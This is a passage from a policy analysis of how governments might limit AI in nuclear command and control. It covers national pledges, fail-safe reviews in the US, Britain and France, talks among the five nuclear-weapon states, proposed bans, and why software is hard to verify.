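Kunertova and SIPRI also give conflicting advice on secrecy. Kunertova wants NATO to hide how its sensitive AI systems work, so that adversaries cannot judge what attacking them would achieve. She also wants allies to agree on responses in advance and delegate some authority to commanders, to avoid paralysis when time is short. SIPRI favours more transparency, including military hotlines and ways to notify other states. Secrecy might protect NATO's systems from attack, but if Russian planners could not tell whether an allied network was able to track their mobile launchers, they would have reason to assume that it could.

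## Pledges, safety reviews or a treaty

A government that wants to make AI in nuclear command safer can promise to keep people in control, have its own systems examined, negotiate with other nuclear-armed states or accept a binding ban. It could make the promise immediately and on its own. A ban would restrict it far more, but rivals would have to agree, and nobody has found a good way to check the software in these systems, which every nuclear-armed state keeps secret.

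### National pledges

Governments give up almost nothing by making a pledge, which helps explain why pledges have wide support. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government keeps its pledge, and two governments can mean different things by the same words. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai therefore wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published their proposals in September 2026 after taking part in an unofficial dialogue. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has endorsed them.

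A joint pledge is harder to obtain than several separate ones. American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed a shared commitment to limit AI in nuclear arsenals before a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, which cited the South China Morning Post. Moscow was wary of formal restrictions. The three presidents' declaration repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), which mentions no commitment on AI in nuclear command. The United States and China had jointly endorsed human control in 2024, and Russia told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role. The three may have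 disagreed about the restrictions or cared more about other subjects. A pledge by the three would not have committed Britain or France, which did not take part.

### What a fail-safe review examines

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of how its nuclear systems could fail, be deceived or be used without authority. *Guarding the unthinkable*, a brief for the European Leadership Network (Berghofer, 2025), traces the nuclear use of "fail-safe" to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The memorandum described bombers that would take off on warning but continue to their targets only if they received a further order, so they would turn back if their radios failed.

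No government has published a standard procedure for such a review, but Berghofer's account of two American ones suggests these steps:

1. The legislature orders the review, and the government gives access to its secrets to people from outside the nuclear organisation.
2. The reviewers list everything that a warning or an order depends on, including sensors, networks, buildings and staff.
3. For each item, they ask how it could break, how an enemy or an insider could misuse it, and whether anything would then prevent a mistaken launch.
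4. They check that the safeguards would still let a genuine order through.
5. They report in secret to the government and the legislature, and other reviewers repeat the exercise when the threats have changed.

AI would add the most work at the third step. Suppose a model merges satellite and radar data in a warning centre. Reviewers could switch it off to see whether officers can still do their job with the older displays. They could also feed it a recording of a false alarm and follow the result up the chain of command to see who questions it. They would need to know who can change the model, since a contractor's update could alter its behaviour after the tests.

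*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American risk-reduction group, argues that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The group adds that people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expert. It would also need help from AI companies, which should provide access for testing, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*.

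### What came of the American reviews

The United States has carried out two comprehensive fail-safe reviews, both ordered by Congress, and is the only country known to have done any. An advisory committee conducted the first between 1990 and 1992. Little about it is public, but Berghofer credits it with at least one result. In the late 1990s the US Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines, which made it harder for a crew to fire them without authority.

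Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. By that October his administration had said nothing in public about the findings, and Berghofer assumed that Congress had not been briefed either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers looked closely at AI, or whether anyone acted on what they found.

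Thirty years passed between the two reviews, but AI models now change within months. A standing body could follow these changes more closely. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation, so that officials weigh the risks of AI alongside each decision to modernise.

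### The case for reviews in Britain and France

Fail-safe reviews are attractive mainly because a government can start one alone. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a network of former officials and other experts, notes that stronger national safeguards would not require "any negotiation, treaty, or verification". The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) makes the same appeal to all countries with nuclear weapons. The leadership group also asked the five nuclear-weapon states to endorse fail-safe measures jointly at the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of governments that includes Germany, has called for regular reviews.

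Berghofer argues that Britain and France should go first because both are spending more on nuclear weapons and coordinating more closely, and neither can be sure that the United States will keep working on risk reduction. She thinks parliamentary oversight would make officials apply safety measures more strictly.

France already does something similar, though French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe" because they regard their arrangements as specific to France. Its system, called government control, keeps the people responsible for the security of the weapons separate from those who would carry out an order to use them. France last revised the system substantially in 2024, to deal with new threats to information systems, and reports to parliament on how it works.

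Britain may also be checking its systems, but it says much less about it. The Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group apparently monitors the deterrent for vulnerabilities, and its work is secret. Berghofer found only one recent parliamentary discussion of the subject, in March 2023, when Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether Britain would hold a review like the American one.

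Britain seems to lack disclosure and perhaps independence. Nothing public shows whether the British group could criticise the ministry as freely as an outside commission could. Outside reviewers would also face a harder choice than the Americans did over Trident. A lock that only London could open would prevent unauthorised use, but it would also defeat the purpose of the sealed letters, because a British commander must be able to fire after an attack has destroyed London.

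Berghofer suggests that the three nuclear allies brief the rest of NATO on how they review their safeguards, in classified sessions if necessary. That would give the non-nuclear allies some of the information they have not asked for in public. She considers a briefing easier than raising the subject at NPT meetings, where adversaries and critics would be present.

A secret review can still fail in ways outsiders would not see. A government could choose friendly reviewers or shelve their report. Reviewers who looked only at the command system could miss an intelligence tool that shapes what the leader believes. Russia would learn nothing from even a perfect British review unless Britain described it.

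### Talks among the five

The five nuclear-weapon states issued joint positions in their regular talks, the P5 process, until 2016 but have been unable to do so more recently, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026). The European Leadership Network found in 2026 that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new measures to reduce risk, although both had become willing to discuss specific tools. When the five explained their nuclear doctrines to each other, they mostly gave formal presentations, which did little to test how a rival might misread those doctrines.

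The process took up AI only recently. In early 2025 it still did not cover the subject, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). In February 2026 an American official called bringing arms control to the five "the next logical, natural step", as Space War reported, while China again refused three-way talks with Washington and Moscow. By November the five had held consultations, according to a headline beside the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026). Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the same association, reports that these talks were closed and covered AI, but the Russian website is a weak source. No proposal from the consultations is publicly known.

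Unofficial talks have produced far more detail. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought together experts from the five countries in the Normandy P5 Initiative. According to the Geneva Centre's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), the experts first held a separate session on AI in nuclear command in December 2023. They held their last roundtable a year later. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that supported the talks, then wrote the framework with the Strategic Foresight Group.

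Several of their proposals concern engineering. Officers should have another source to compare with any learning system that helps detect threats. Governments should physically disconnect launch systems from warning and decision-support systems, and study backup algorithms trained on different data. Any of the five could take these steps alone.

Other proposals require cooperation between rivals. The five nuclear-weapon states would promise not to use AI to falsify data in each other's nuclear systems, spread corrupted training data, or attack command systems and crisis communications. They would set up a channel for reporting AI malfunctions, and their senior officers would meet every two years. The five leaders could issue a joint statement, modelled on the one of January 2022, either to start this work or to conclude it.

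The promise not to attack command systems would be the hardest to obtain, since the framework warns that nuclear powers are tempted to target each other's forces and command. It also says agreement would be difficult, partly because the five governments may not yet have decided how they will use AI in nuclear command, which would make it hard for negotiators to give up specific uses.

### SIPRI's steps between a pledge and a treaty

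Su and colleagues proposed several intermediate measures in their October 2025 report for SIPRI. Within each country, regulators could set stricter standards for AI in nuclear systems than elsewhere, as the European Union's AI Act does for riskier civilian uses. Allies could assess the risks of AI with a common method. Su and colleagues compare this with earlier cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

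They also suggest rules on how armed forces use AI, regardless of what software they own. These rules would follow the example of two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted military conduct but not the number of weapons. In 1972, the two countries agreed that their navies would not simulate attacks on each other's ships. In 1989, they agreed to avoid dangerous acts such as harmful interference with command networks.

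Rules of conduct are easier to check than rules about software, because a captain can see that a drone has come too close without knowing how it works. They would help least with missile submarines, which matter most to Britain and France. Britain could not ask Russian underwater drones to stay 10 kilometres from a submarine without revealing where the submarine was. Governments could instead agree to keep drones out of areas near naval bases, though a navy that wanted to follow submarines out of port would have good reason to refuse.

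Su and colleagues do not expect states to create a new forum for these measures. The P5 process and the NPT leave out some nuclear-armed states. A wider meeting may lack the most important participant, the United States, which did not attend the first UN exchange on military AI, in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare (2026).

### What a binding rule would ban

Proposals for binding limits, or for promises that could become binding, cover quite different uses:

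| Use to be banned | Who proposes it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons | Jiang; the Future of Life Institute, for pre-emptive strikes | Almost nothing before a launch |
| Autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons | Su and colleagues | Some vehicles, but not their software and often not their warheads |
| AI that attacks nuclear command systems without human approval | Jiang and Sisson | Some attacks, but not whether a person ordered them |
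| All AI in nuclear command, control and communications | The House of Lords committee of 2023 | Almost nothing |

Su and colleagues regard a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal because no such system is thought to be in operation. Most states would give up nothing they now have, but Russia might have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it is reportedly developing. The ban might also have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling a drone conventional. Armed forces that want large autonomous aircraft for conventional war would then have a reason to object.

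This ban would not cover AI used for warning and advice, which pose most of the danger specialists discuss. The Lords' proposal would cover both, but neither Britain nor anyone else could prove compliance.

The strongest support for binding rules comes from states that have no nuclear weapons. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in command and early warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced them anyway, citing new British and French steps to help people affected by nuclear tests. But such help doesn't require a government to give up any control over its forces,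 even if the conference prompted it.

### Why software resists inspection

Arms control inspectors have long checked weapons without learning how they work. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Software has no equivalent of these covers, because to tell whether a program rates the likelihood of an attack, inspectors would need to see how it works and what it is connected to, which is what the owner wants to hide.

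Even with full access, inspectors could not confirm what software a country used after they left. Engineers could install a different program an hour later, and satellites would not detect the change. A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could use it to check that the file was unaltered, but they would have to rely on the warning centre's own computer to confirm that it was running that file.

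The Future of Life Institute accepts that demanding transparency about algorithms may be "utopian". It would start with explainability, so that a country's own officers can understand a system's output, and leave transparency between rivals for the distant future.

### What governments could show instead

A state could still give others some evidence about its practices by publishing a doctrine that names the tasks it will not give to AI. The Future of Life Institute wants all five to do this, and Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse such national declarations. A government could lie in its doctrine, but it would also have to mislead its parliament and many of its officers, any of whom might object.

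States could also agree on test standards without exchanging results. A standard might require new warning software to run alongside the old system for several years, or require engineers to test it with deliberately corrupted data. Foreign specialists could then point out a missing test without seeing the software or learning whether it had passed the others.

Exchanges on procedure could begin with vocabulary. Berghofer notes that "fail-safe" is hard to translate into Russian or Chinese and suggests that the five write a glossary. Officials could then explain which bodies review their safeguards and how often. These would be modest steps, but a British officer who knew that Russian staff had to confirm a warning with a second source would have less reason to fear a hasty launch.

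Notice of incidents would be the most useful in a crisis. Suppose an American model wrongly detects a launch, and bomber crews start their engines before officers find the error. Russian satellites might detect the activity, but Moscow would not know the reason for it. Washington could say that the alarm was false and the crews were standing down without revealing anything about the model. The two capitals have had a hotline since 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. Su and colleagues propose dedicated hotlines for AI. The recipient might not trust such a message, however, because a government that was preparing an attack would have every reason to send the same one.

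### Whether openness helps attackers

The main objection to all these disclosures is that an enemy could use them. Knowing which model interprets radar data would help Russia deceive it, and a list of uncorrected faults from a fail-safe review would help even more.

Berghofer replies that a state can describe its procedures without giving technical details. French law sets out publicly who is responsible for the security of the weapons and who would carry out an order, and she sees no sign that this has compromised any secret. Britain could name the bodies that check its systems, say whether their members are independent, and confirm that those bodies examine AI.

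Her reply works for how oversight is organised but less well for the rules officers follow during an alert. If a government announced that its officers downgrade a warning whenever radar does not confirm it, an attacker would know to blind the radar first. Governments could safely publish who may overrule the software and how those people are trained, while keeping secret what evidence would lead them to overrule it.
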